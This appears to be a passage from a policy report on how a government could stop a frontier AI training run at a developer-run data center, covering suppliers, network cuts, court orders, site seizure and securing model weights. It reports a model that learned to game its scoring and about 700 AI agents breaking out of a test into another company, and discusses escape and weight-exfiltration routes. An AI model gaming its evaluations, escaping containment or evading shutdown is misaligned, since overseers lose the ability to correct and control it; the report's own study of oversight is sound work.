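These loss estimates are probably too high, since many faulty chips work again after a restart or repair, but they could be too low if one broken chip idles its neighbors. In the 2024 cluster, which had eight chips per server, the loss after 90 days would have been 16% if every fault had idled a whole server and nobody had moved good chips between servers. A shortage of cables, switches or cooling pumps would increase the losses. Even so, a 90-day run would finish only somewhat late, and a developer with a stockpile of spares might not notice a delay.

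Withholding new chips would hurt more. If Nvidia had not yet delivered the chips for Colossus 2's planned expansion and refused to do so, the site would stay at about 61% of the size Epoch AI expects it to reach in early 2027. The training run in progress would continue, but the next one would have to be smaller or slower than planned.

### Cutting the fiber

The site's operator owns the cables that join the chips inside it, so a carrier can't disconnect them. If a carrier cut off the site, a training run with its data on site would continue, but users and any engineers who work elsewhere would lose access. Those engineers could travel to the site, though at Colossus they might still be able to connect remotely through Starlink, the satellite network SpaceX owns.

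A training run could still fail if it needed something outside the site. Meta's system saves checkpoints to remote storage. If that storage were off-site and the software waited for each save to finish, the run would stall until someone changed the settings. Some runs also need the internet because the model practices using it. A developer who expected a disconnection could prepare for these problems.

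Training spread over distant sites depends much more on carriers. Suppose the sites are training a model with two trillion parameters and exchange two bytes per parameter at every step, which takes 20 seconds. That is 4 terabytes every 20 seconds:

4 terabytes × 8 bits ÷ 20 seconds = 1.6 terabits per second

A satellite link of one gigabit per second would take almost nine hours for a single exchange, so without fiber the sites could no longer train together this way. If each site had a full copy of the model, as each group of chips does in Meta's design, one site might continue training alone, but more slowly.

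Some training methods need far less communication. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, published in 2023, lets groups of chips work separately for about 500 steps between exchanges. With this method, the sites in the same example would need an average of 3.2 gigabits per second, which several satellite links might provide. DeepMind first tested DiLoCo on much smaller models, so the largest runs may not tolerate such long gaps. Still, the method makes disconnecting sites a less dependable way to stop a run.

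Cutting the fiber is more useful for keeping the model on site. The 28-terabyte checkpoint from the earlier example would take about 62 hours to send over a one-gigabit satellite link, compared with 37 minutes over the fiber. Because batteries can keep a site running after a power cut, officials would do better to cut the fiber first and the power immediately after. Someone could still carry the checkpoint out on a large solid-state drive, so officials would also need guards at the doors.

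A carrier can disable a line from its control center in minutes. Large sites usually have lines from several carriers and may own some fiber, so officials would need to find every route. They would also need legal authority. Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or a threat of war. At other times, carriers would presumably want a court order before disconnecting a paying customer.

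### What a lender can do after a default

A fund or leasing company may own a developer's chips, as Valor may do at Colossus. More often a lender has a security interest, meaning a right to take the chips if the borrower defaults. American lenders usually file notices of these interests in public state registers, so a government could identify many of the lenders within a day.

The loan contract defines what counts as a default. Missed payments do, and breaking the law often does too, although the borrower usually gets time to fix the problem. If Congress banned a training run and the developer continued, a lender might be able to declare a default, but it would have no duty to do so.

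When a borrower defaults, American commercial law gives the lender a power very close to a kill switch. Section 9-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted with small variations, lets the lender take the equipment or leave it in place and "render equipment unusable". Article 2A gives leasing companies a similar right. Without a court order, neither may breach the peace, and courts generally count breaking a lock or pushing past a guard as a breach. A lender that met resistance at a guarded data center would have to sue for possession, which can take weeks or months.

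A lender with its own credentials for the servers might be able to disable the chips remotely, without having to get past the guards. If the developer couldn't revoke those credentials, the lender would be an intermediary by the earlier test. A government that wanted a second party to be able to disable the chips could encourage lenders to ask for such access.

Bankruptcy can delay repossession further. When a company files, the law automatically bars most creditors from seizing its property. The company can usually keep using the chips while the court decides what to do, as long as it protects the lender against their loss of value. A developer could therefore file on the day a lender's agents arrived and keep training, if it had enough cash for electricity and staff.

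The lender would probably prefer to leave the chips running and collect the income anyway, because chips lose value every month and are slow to remove. At the pace of Musk's team in Sacramento, removing 100,000 chips in almost 1,400 racks would take six days, and the lender would then have to find another building with enough power. A lender can refuse new loans much faster, perhaps within days, but that would not stop training on chips the developer has already bought.

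### The suppliers compared

The table assumes that each supplier is willing to act and has the legal right to do so.

| Supplier | Action | Speed against a run under way | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Disable installed chips remotely | No known ability | None |
| Chip maker | Refuse spare parts | About 2% to 4% of chips lost in 90 days | One customer |
| Chip maker | Refuse new chips | No effect until the developer needs them | One customer |
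| Licensing office, for future chips | Refuse to renew licenses | Up to the length of a license | Individual chips |
| Network carriers | Disconnect one site | Minutes, but a self-contained run continues | Everything that uses the outside network |
| Network carriers | Cut the links between distant sites | Minutes, though one site may continue alone | Everything that uses those links |
| Lender or lessor | Disable or repossess chips after a default | Weeks or months, longer in bankruptcy | The chips it financed |
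| Lender | Refuse new loans | No effect while the developer has cash | One borrower |

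## Ordering the developer to stop, and seizing the site

SpaceX's engineers could stop a Grok training run at Colossus 2 within minutes and leave everything else there running. None of the company's suppliers can do that, so the most direct course for a government is to order the developer to stop. Several American laws might support such an order, though Congress wrote none of them for training runs. The developer would also carry out the order itself and report its own compliance. If it refused, the government might have to take over the building.

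### From an order to a confirmed stop

An order would go through roughly five steps:

1. Officials choose a law to rely on and name the company that controls the machines. For Grok, that is SpaceX.
2. They deliver the order. A court injunction binds a company's officers and employees once they know about it, even from an email, so an engineer who knowingly restarts the run can personally be in contempt.
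3. The developer turns off the software that restarts failed jobs, saves a final checkpoint, stops the run and cancels the credentials that could start it again.
4. Someone confirms that the run has stopped and hasn't resumed at another site.
5. If the developer refuses or stalls, a judge or an agency imposes penalties.

The third step is easy to get wrong, because a run that restarts automatically after faults might resume within minutes of an engineer stopping it. The order should also specify what happens to the final checkpoint. The developer will want it in case a court later lifts the order, and investigators may want it as evidence.

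In June 2026, the Commerce Department and Anthropic completed the first three steps in one evening, though for two finished models rather than a training run.

### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. A version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, went only to a small group of organizations working on cyberdefense. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) summarizes the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused.

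The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so it cut off everyone.

Sacks said the technique could make Fable work as a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic then trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The department lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s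 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Fable through their clouds, so the government could have approached these three intermediaries. It wrote to the developer instead, and one letter was enough to remove the model from all three clouds.

The letter's legal basis was weak. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, without public rulemaking, that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but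 applied to foreigners everywhere. It's also doubtful that answering a foreigner's question exports anything, since the user receives text, not the weights. War on the Rocks reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that no statute authorized the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

Anthropic obeyed within hours anyway, while objecting in public. Other developers seem to have concluded that they should comply too. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, then waited until July for approval to release it widely. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need permission in practice, whatever the official policy. The administration finished a "voluntary framework" for new models in August but kept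 it secret. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered. The executive order behind the framework cites no statute that would support compulsory licensing, according to Just Security.

So officials can get a lot from a developer that wants to stay on good terms with Washington, even when their legal theory is doubtful. The June episode is much weaker evidence of what they could get from a developer that decides to fight.

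### Withdrawing a model without halting its training

The June letter didn't require Anthropic to switch off any chips, and the company's American staff could still use both models. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the company trained its new classifier while Fable was offline.

Withdrawing a model protects the public from its misuse. It does little about a model that is dangerous inside the company, for example because it can break out of its test environment or because the developer is using it to build a stronger successor. Addressing those dangers requires stopping the training or the internal use.

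Export controls are poorly suited to stopping a training run because they regulate transfers. Rozenshtein thinks they fit a model's weights best, since the weights are the technology itself. The Commerce Department could perhaps bar a developer from letting foreign employees handle the weights of a half-trained model. This could badly slow the run at a company with many foreign researchers, but citizens and permanent residents could continue it.

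Developers sometimes interrupt training on their own. In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back part of the training of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, after finding that the model had learned to game its scoring. In April it froze some of the environments in which its models practice. Perez notes that Anthropic disclosed neither delay until August. The company could evidently interrupt training without much trouble. But if outsiders can't tell when a developer has paused training, they may also be unable to tell when it falsely claims to have done so.

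The word "pause" can also be misleading. In August OpenAI said it had paused the internal work on its Astra model that didn't meet stricter security rules, but development continued in isolated test environments.

### Legal grounds for halting a run

The table applies five existing powers to an American company that is training a model on its own machines in the United States.

| Legal basis | What the government needs | What it could achieve | Penalty for disobeying |
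|---|---|---|---|
| Court injunction | A violation of some law | Stop the run and preserve records | Contempt: fines, or jail for executives |
| Search and seizure warrant | Probable cause to think that evidence or tools of a crime are on site | Copy data or remove machines | Agents can force entry and arrest anyone who obstructs them |
| Defense Production Act | A national defense need for the computing | Reassign chips to other work | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison |
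| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Block dealings in property that foreigners have an interest in | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| Export controls | A controlled item and a transfer to a foreigner | Keep foreigners away from the model | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |

An injunction is the best fit because a judge can specify exactly what the developer must stop doing. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order the same day without hearing the other side, and the order can last up to 14 days. But the government has to show that the developer is probably breaking some law, and no federal statute forbids training a large model. The lawsuit over Colossus 2's turbines had to rely on air pollution law.

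In an old exception, *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against railroad strikers that no statute had clearly authorized, because the strike blocked the mail and interstate commerce. Government lawyers might cite the case if a model were about to do enormous damage. But judges have since become much warier of orders without a basis in legislation, and the danger from a half-trained model would be harder to prove than a blocked railroad.

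Prosecutors can get a warrant within hours, but only in connection with a crime, most plausibly hacking. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to stay inside a test, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. If something similar happened during training, the machines would probably hold evidence, even if prosecutors could never show that a person had intended the break-in. Investigators who only want evidence normally copy it and leave. To keep the machines off, they would have to seize them as tools of the crime, and the owner could ask a judge to return them.

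The Defense Production Act is usually used to make companies put military orders first. It also lets the president "allocate" materials, services and facilities for national defense, provided Congress has kept that part in force. Under a similar wartime law, the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close in October 1942, hoping that the miners would mine copper and other metals the war effort needed instead. A president could try to halt a developer's work in the same way, by assigning its cluster to cyberdefense for several months. The cyberdefense work would have to be genuine, though, and SpaceX would reply that the Pentagon already considers training Grok a defense need.

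IEEPA is a worse fit because it deals with foreign threats and foreign property, and it exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Officials could point to a developer's foreign investors, but a shareholder in SpaceX doesn't own the chips in Memphis.

### What AI laws say about stopping

Laws written specifically for AI add very little. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies from the United States, Europe and Asia and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system in operation. The other four deal with a service or its use, for example by suspending a chatbot. Perez found no law in force that covers the servers, chips or power supply. No American AI law lets an official halt a running system.

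The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These orders can take a model off the European market, but they don't stop anyone from training its successor outside the EU, for example in Tennessee.

Two American bills went further. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers and operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a training run as well as a finished model. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime.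 The bill's measures mostly concern models in use, so it might not cover a training run that had not yet caused an incident.

From January 2027, the revised version of New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report serious safety incidents to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must also alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Perez points out that the Act doesn't specify what either recipient should do next or give them the power to interrupt the model. The state can spell out the reporting duties in its rules, which are still in draft, but an agency can't use rules to give itself a shutdown power that the legislature left out.

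The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't mention halting a system either. It is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor couldn't order a developer to stop, but one who already knew the developer's systems would be useful for confirming that it had.

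Congress has given the Federal Aviation Administration powers designed for grounding aircraft in an emergency. After two crashes, the agency used them to ground the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, with immediate effect and before anyone had established the cause. It let the planes fly again 20 months later, once it had specified the repairs.

Without such a statute, a broad halt could fail in court. Perez recounts that after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a new order with the same effect, and an appeals court later held that this was not contempt. An order against one run, with reasons specific to that model, would be easier to defend than a ban on all large runs.

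On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

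Under those laws, private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property. California's supreme court made this easier to show in 2023 by counting staff time that an organization diverts to fighting the practice. The nonprofits still have to persuade a judge that developing a model is unlawful or unfair, and that California law can govern what SpaceX does in Memphis. They will probably lose on at least one of these points. But if they won, the developers would face the same contempt penalties as if the government had sued.

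### Checking that the run has stopped

Regulators have had to rely on a company's word before. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Everalbum had 90 days to delete them and then had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Perez observes that an outsider can't easily check such a claim, because anyone with access to a model can copy it quickly.

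A halt to training is somewhat easier to check than a deletion, because a large training run needs a large cluster. But a power meter might not show the halt. If SpaceX stopped training Grok, it would want to put the idle chips to other use, perhaps by renting them to Anthropic, and the site's power use might hardly fall.

The developer could also have moved the run elsewhere, so it would have to list every cluster it owns or rents, and someone would have to keep checking the large ones while the order lasted.

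### A developer that stalls

Large American companies rarely defy a court outright, but they often comply grudgingly. A federal court ordered Apple to let app makers link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and showed users a discouraging warning screen. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt, and an appeals court upheld that finding. The Supreme Court has since agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating only the "spirit" of an injunction. Until it rules, an order to stop training should state explicitly everything it prohibits. It should identify the model, cover any copy at any site, and state whether the developer may keep testing or fine-tuning it.

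Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, was closer to a developer-run site because its founder, Ladar Levison, controlled the system himself. In 2013 a court ordered him to give the FBI the service's encryption keys. He handed them over as 11 pages of nearly unreadable 4-point type. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day, and he supplied a usable copy two days later. He also shut down the service, which the FBI had not asked for.

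A fine of $5,000 a day would mean nothing to SpaceX, but judges can set fines that grow. In 2023 a court fined Twitter for missing a deadline to hand over data from Donald Trump's account. The fine started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily. Twitter was three days late:

$50,000 + $100,000 + $200,000 = $350,000

After 15 days the total would have been about $1.6 billion, more than Anthropic's monthly rent under the June terms. Very few companies could treat that as a cost of doing business. A judge can also jail executives until they comply. These penalties work within days or weeks, which is fast enough to stop most training runs but too slow if officials think a model might escape within hours.

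### When a president may seize a plant

A government that can't wait for fines to work might take over the site. The leading case on this arose in April 1952, during the Korean War. Steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer ordered the companies' presidents to keep the mills running as managers for the government. The companies obeyed the order but challenged it in court.

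In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that President Truman had no power to seize the steel mills. A president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize private property, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power for labor disputes. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action, weakest when Congress has opposed it, and uncertain when Congress has said nothing. Congress has said nothing about seizing data centers, so a president's authority to seize one would probably be uncertain.

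Truman still held the mills for eight weeks. A judge ruled against him after three, but higher courts let the seizure continue until the Supreme Court decided the case. An unlawful seizure could therefore stop a 90-day training run for much of its planned length. Judges might act faster today, especially if the government's reasons were weak.

The seizure laws Congress has passed are meant to keep factories working. One from 1948, still in the US Code, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill a priority order for the armed forces. This law would be much more useful for keeping Colossus 2 running Grok for the Pentagon than for shutting it down. The Defense Production Act once included a broader power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. Truman could have used that power to seize the steel mills, but his lawyers said the procedure was too slow.

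### An owner who wouldn't leave

The steel companies cooperated while they fought in court, but Sewell Avery, chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, did not cooperate. He had refused to follow a wartime labor board's order to extend a union contract, and in April 1944 President Roosevelt had the government seize the company's Chicago premises. Avery would not hand over control or leave his office, so two soldiers carried him out.

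The government left about two weeks later, but the dispute continued. In December the Army took over Montgomery Ward properties in seven cities and kept them until October 1945. The Army held only part of a national chain, so the seized stores still had to deal with a head office that was fighting the seizure.

Avery's lawyers argued that the seizure law covered plants that produced things, not shops. A judge agreed in January 1945, but an appeals court disagreed by 2 to 1. The Supreme Court dropped the case as moot after the Army left. SpaceX could make a similar argument about the 1948 law, which refers to "articles or materials", because a data center produces neither in the ordinary sense.

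Removing Avery took minutes, but the government then had to run a business without his help. Seizing a data center would be harder if the government wanted to keep it working, but easier if it only wanted to turn the site off.

### What the government would owe

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, even temporarily. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years to wash soldiers' clothes. The Supreme Court held in 1949 that the owner could claim compensation for lost customers as well as for the use of the building.

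For Colossus 2 the bill would be large. At the roughly $8,400 a month that Google pays SpaceX for each chip, the fair rent for the site's 440,000 chips would be:

440,000 × $8,400 = $3.7 billion a month

A court might settle on a lower figure, because anyone renting 440,000 chips at once would get a discount. The government wouldn't have to pay before seizing the site, because owners normally sue for compensation afterward.

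The government might not have to compensate a developer it orders to stop. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court denied compensation to the owners of gold mines that the government had closed during World War II, largely because it had never taken possession of them. Courts now weigh several factors, including how much the owner lost, so a developer might still be compensated. But seizing the site is more likely to require compensation, which gives officials a strong financial reason to order a shutdown and leave the developer in charge of the building, even if they don't trust it.

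Chips lose value quickly, and their owner might have no claim to compensation if agents hold the machines as evidence. In 2008 a federal appeals court denied compensation to AmeriSource, a drug wholesaler that prosecutors hadn't accused of anything, although its drugs had expired while the government kept them for a trial.

### Turning off the machines and keeping the weights

Officials who took over a data center would need people who understood it. Perez's account of the 2013 rail disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, shows how a careful shutdown can go wrong. Firefighters put out a fire on a parked oil train and, following railway instructions, switched off the locomotive, which had been supplying the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, and the train rolled downhill into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Someone who shut off a data center's cooling pumps while the chips were still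 running could wreck billions of dollars' worth of equipment, though the site wouldn't explode as the train did.

The developer's staff know the right order of steps, and a court can make them testify or hand over passwords. But it can't make them work for the government, and they could resign. Oracle or another company that runs similar clusters might lend engineers, but they would need time to learn the site. A few electricians and cooling technicians would probably be enough just to shut it down.

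Securing the weights takes different skills, and turning off the machines too early can make it harder. If the storage is encrypted, a running server keeps the key in memory and loses it when the power is cut. The FBI planned for this problem when it arrested Ross Ulbricht, who ran the drug market Silk Road, in a San Francisco library in 2013. Agents distracted him and grabbed his laptop while it was unlocked.

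At a site the size of Colossus 2, agents would have to disconnect the outside network, keep the power on, and have specialists copy the weights and keys before anyone shut down the servers. If the servers shut down first, a judge could order the developer to produce the keys, since a corporation has no right against self-incrimination. The agents would also need the access logs to find out who had copied the weights and where the copies went.

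Barnett and colleagues rate restrictions on a data center as technically ready, but say the security of model weights still needs significant work. A seizure would involve both. Marshals could lock the breakers at Colossus 2 and know that the chips there were off. But if someone had copied a checkpoint to storage in another state the night before, the marshals would have to learn that the copy existed and then get another warrant.

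## Whether the missing intermediary weakens the state, and proposed remedies

The case for thinking that developer-run sites weaken the state goes roughly like this:

1. Stopping a training run through management software is faster and more selective than cutting the power or seizing the building.
2. Only someone with administrative control can do it.
3. At a developer-run site, only the developer has that control.
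4. The developer may delay or refuse.
5. So a government has only slower or blunter means there.

The conclusion holds when a developer refuses to cooperate. But refusal reduces the state's precision and information more than its ability to stop the run, and the loss is greater at a cluster of a few thousand chips than at a campus like Colossus 2.

### How much faster and more selective software is

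A cloud company can use software to shut down a customer's machines in minutes. Cutting a site's power takes little longer, unless the site has its own generators or large batteries. Getting the legal authority will probably take longer than either. An extra hour hardly matters in a 90-day run, but it could matter a great deal if a model were breaking out of its test environment.

Administrative control has a much larger advantage in selectivity. A power cut can spare the other work at Colossus 2 only if officials know which racks are training Grok. Administrative control matters partly because it comes with that information. An official who already had a current list of those racks could do some of the same work by hand.

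The argument doesn't account for a cloud company's ability to block a run before it begins. Heim and colleagues suggest that a law could forbid cloud companies to supply computing for a run above a certain size until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval. When the developer owns the chips, nobody else can refuse to supply computing when the run begins. The nearest equivalents are refusing to sell the chips or connect the power, but those decisions may come a year or more earlier, when outsiders can't know what the site will train.

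### Whether a cloud company would be more willing

An intermediary adds to the state's power to stop a run only when the developer refuses and the intermediary doesn't. Suppose developers refuse 10 orders in every 100. If cloud companies decide independently and also refuse a tenth of the time, one order in 100 fails. If they share the developers' interests and refuse half of the orders that developers refuse, five fail:

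10 × 0.1 = 1

10 × 0.5 = 5

These rates are invented, but they show what the disagreement turns on. The independent companies rescue nine orders and the interested ones only five.

Cloud companies often share interests with the AI developers they serve. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and both sell it computing while developing their own models. Such ties don't guarantee loyalty, though. The government's complaint about Fable in June 2026 began with a weakness that Amazon's researchers had found. Heim and colleagues propose rules to keep cloud companies sufficiently independent of their customers, and antitrust action to limit the partnerships that give both sides the most reason to collude. Without such rules, a cloud intermediary may be least useful to the government in overseeing the few developers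 with the most important models.

Developers also have reasons to obey. Anthropic obeyed in June, and engineers who helped a developer defy a court could be held in contempt.

### Large sites are easy to find

In their 2025 paper, Barnett and colleagues consider AI that is confined to data centers fairly simple to shut down, but they aren't sure that anyone could shut down AI that had spread to personal computers. The ideas they list for further research on that problem include switching off parts of the electrical grid and using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area. A developer-run campus is easier to shut down because it has a known address and its owner has executives whom a judge can jail.

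Without a cloud intermediary, the state loses its better method of control but keeps a workable one, because large developer-run sites are hard to hide. These sites are no easier to control than clouds, since a cloud company's largest clusters are just as big and just as hard to hide. A fixed site also doesn't keep the training run in place, because a checkpoint can be sent over fiber long before anyone could move the chips.

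### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett, the lead author on that 2025 paper, has since made a more pessimistic case in *The Closing Window* (2026). It lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible. The almost irreversible ones include more efficient training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

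Developers running their own large data centers is not among the 15. Barnett considers it an advantage that most AI computing capacity is in relatively few large sites, and he worries about chips spreading to many small owners. He recommends limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, which would keep an intermediary for them but would not affect companies like SpaceX.

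Small owners matter because of the efficiency gains he is concerned about. The computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, depending on the estimate. The table applies both rates to a model that needs 100,000 chips today, assuming the same chips and training time.

| Time from now | Chips needed if efficiency triples yearly | Chips needed if it rises 60-fold yearly |
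|---|---|---|
| Today | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 year | 33,300 | 1,670 |
| 2 years | 11,100 | 28 |
| 3 years | 3,700 | 1 |

At the rates implied by Epoch AI's figures for Colossus, chips equivalent to 3,700 H100s would draw 3 to 5 MW. They would fit in an average Digital Realty building, and neither a satellite photograph nor a utility's list of its largest customers would single out the site. A cloud company's billing records would still show a customer using 3,700 chips for three months. The missing intermediary therefore becomes a bigger problem as the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model falls.

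The newest models will probably still come from the largest sites, because developers tend to use efficiency gains to build better ones. So a government that could control only those sites might slow the leading developers, but it would gradually lose control over what others could copy.

Barnett also argues that timing matters. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. An order that arrives on day 80 of a 90-day run can still stop the developer from finishing the model, but not if litigation delays compliance by two weeks. A refusal that would normally be a nuisance could therefore have permanent effects, which strengthens the argument that developer-run sites weaken the state.

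The paper is less persuasive on how soon governments have to act. Its evidence shows that chips are spreading and that training across scattered sites is improving, but not how far either trend can go before restraint becomes impossible. Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows where the points of no return are and concludes that governments should act early. That argument is reasonable for cheap measures, such as a chip register, but weaker for expensive ones, because it would justify them equally well in any year.

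### Three identical clusters

Imagine three identical clusters of 100,000 chips in the same American state. One is in a managed cloud, the second is in a hall the developer rents from a landlord, and the third is in the developer's own building, with its own gas plant. Each uses three-quarters of its chips to train a model and the rest to answer users' questions. A court orders an end to the training at all three. The developers refuse to help, but the cloud company and the landlord obey.

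The scores in the table are rough judgments of what the government can achieve without the developer, from 0 (nothing useful) to 3 (all of it, quickly).

| Power | Managed cloud | Colocated | Developer-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what is running | 2: chip-hours and traffic, but not the model | 1: electricity use and deliveries | 1: electricity use and satellite images |
| Stopping it | 3: the provider shuts down the machines | 3: the landlord opens the breakers | 2: officials have to cut the grid and the gas, then wait for the batteries |
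| Stopping only that run | 2: possible once the provider works out which machines to stop | 1: spares other tenants, but not the developer's users | 0: everything stops |
| Preventing a restart | 2: the provider can give the chips to someone else | 1: the hall stays dark, but the developer still owns the chips | 1: the same, if guards stay |
| Securing the weights | 1: the provider can freeze the copies it stores | 0 | 0 |
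| Total out of 15 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The largest gap between the cloud and the developer-run cluster is in stopping only the training run. If officials were willing to stop everything, that row would no longer matter and the totals would be 8, 5 and 4 out of 12. The gap in stopping the run at all is only one point, mostly because of the gas plant and the batteries.

If the developers cooperate, the differences nearly disappear, because their own engineers can stop the run cleanly in any building. The cloud cluster's one remaining advantage is that the provider's records let officials check what the developer tells them. If both the developer and the cloud company refuse, the cloud cluster scores about as badly as the developer-run one. It could be worse in practice, because cutting the power might also stop the machines of hospitals and banks that rent from the same company.

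### Reactors and mines

Regulators in other industries routinely shut down owner-operated sites without going through an intermediary. On March 24, 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a tip that operators at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, were sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the plant to shut down. One of the two reactors was already off for refueling, and the company's staff shut down the other. Both stayed off for more than two years.

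The NRC could enforce its shutdown order without being able to operate the reactor's controls from its offices. American law forbids anyone to possess or run a reactor without a license, so the owner, Philadelphia Electric, could have lost its right to run the plant if it had defied the order. The order took effect immediately, and the company could ask for a hearing afterward. The NRC needed only to have lost reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely; it didn't have to prove that an accident was about to happen. A government trying to stop an AI training run today would have to show that the developer was probably breaking some law.

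Mine inspectors can act even faster. Under a 1977 federal law, an inspector who finds an "imminent danger" must order the operator to withdraw people from the affected area, and needs no judge's permission. A danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before the operator can fix it. The order can cover one tunnel or the whole mine, and people stay out until an inspector decides the danger has passed. The operator can appeal to an independent commission.

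Mine inspectors can rely on clear measurements. Federal rules, for example, require miners to leave a working area when methane reaches 1.5% of the air. AI has no equivalent threshold, and Barnett notes that it is hard to translate a model's test results into a level of risk. The NRC's approach at Peach Bottom may be easier to copy because it depended on how the staff behaved. An inspector at a data center could tell that someone had switched off the safety monitoring, or that 20,000 chips were doing unregistered work, without judging how dangerous the model was.

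### A license to possess a large cluster

Congress could require a license to possess a cluster above a certain size, as it did for nuclear reactors. One possible cutoff is Biden's reporting threshold of roughly 50,000 H100s. The license could require the owner to keep a register of large jobs, admit inspectors and obey stop orders immediately, with a right to appeal afterward. Heim and colleagues suggest licensing cloud companies in a similar way and making access to the most advanced chips depend on following the rules.

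Licensing large sites would give the government legal authority it mostly lacks now. It would also help prevent a stopped training run from restarting elsewhere, because any other site large enough to continue the run would need a license too, and the regulator could forbid all license holders to resume it. However, the size threshold would have to fall as training became more efficient, which would require many more owners to get licenses.

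Political abuse is the most serious danger. Whoever controls the licenses could threaten a developer for criticizing the president or reward one that launches military satellites. The administration that restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 was defending xAI's power supply in court the same week. Whatever its reasons for each decision, a licensing office would have given it much more power to punish or favor developers. Barnett and colleagues concede that their proposals would greatly expand government authority over AI.

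Supporters can reply that officials already have this power informally, without published rules or a clear right of appeal. A statute could limit the grounds for a stop order, require written reasons and give a court a few days to review them. It could also give the decision to a bipartisan commission like the NRC. Such a commission's independence is limited, however, as President Trump showed when he fired an NRC commissioner in June 2025 without giving a cause. Quick court review seems more dependable, although judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

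### Rehearsing the shutdown

A shutdown plan would name the people who can stop each job, list the machines the job uses, and give the order of the steps, including when it is safe to turn off the cooling. American nuclear plants must hold a full emergency exercise every two years. An AI developer could rehearse its shutdown plan more often than that and let officials watch.

Developers would object to the cost, but it should be small. Suppose the owner of a 100,000-chip cluster stops everything for two hours, four times a year. At two dollars per chip-hour, the lost time is worth:

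4 × 2 hours × 100,000 chips × $2 = $1.6 million

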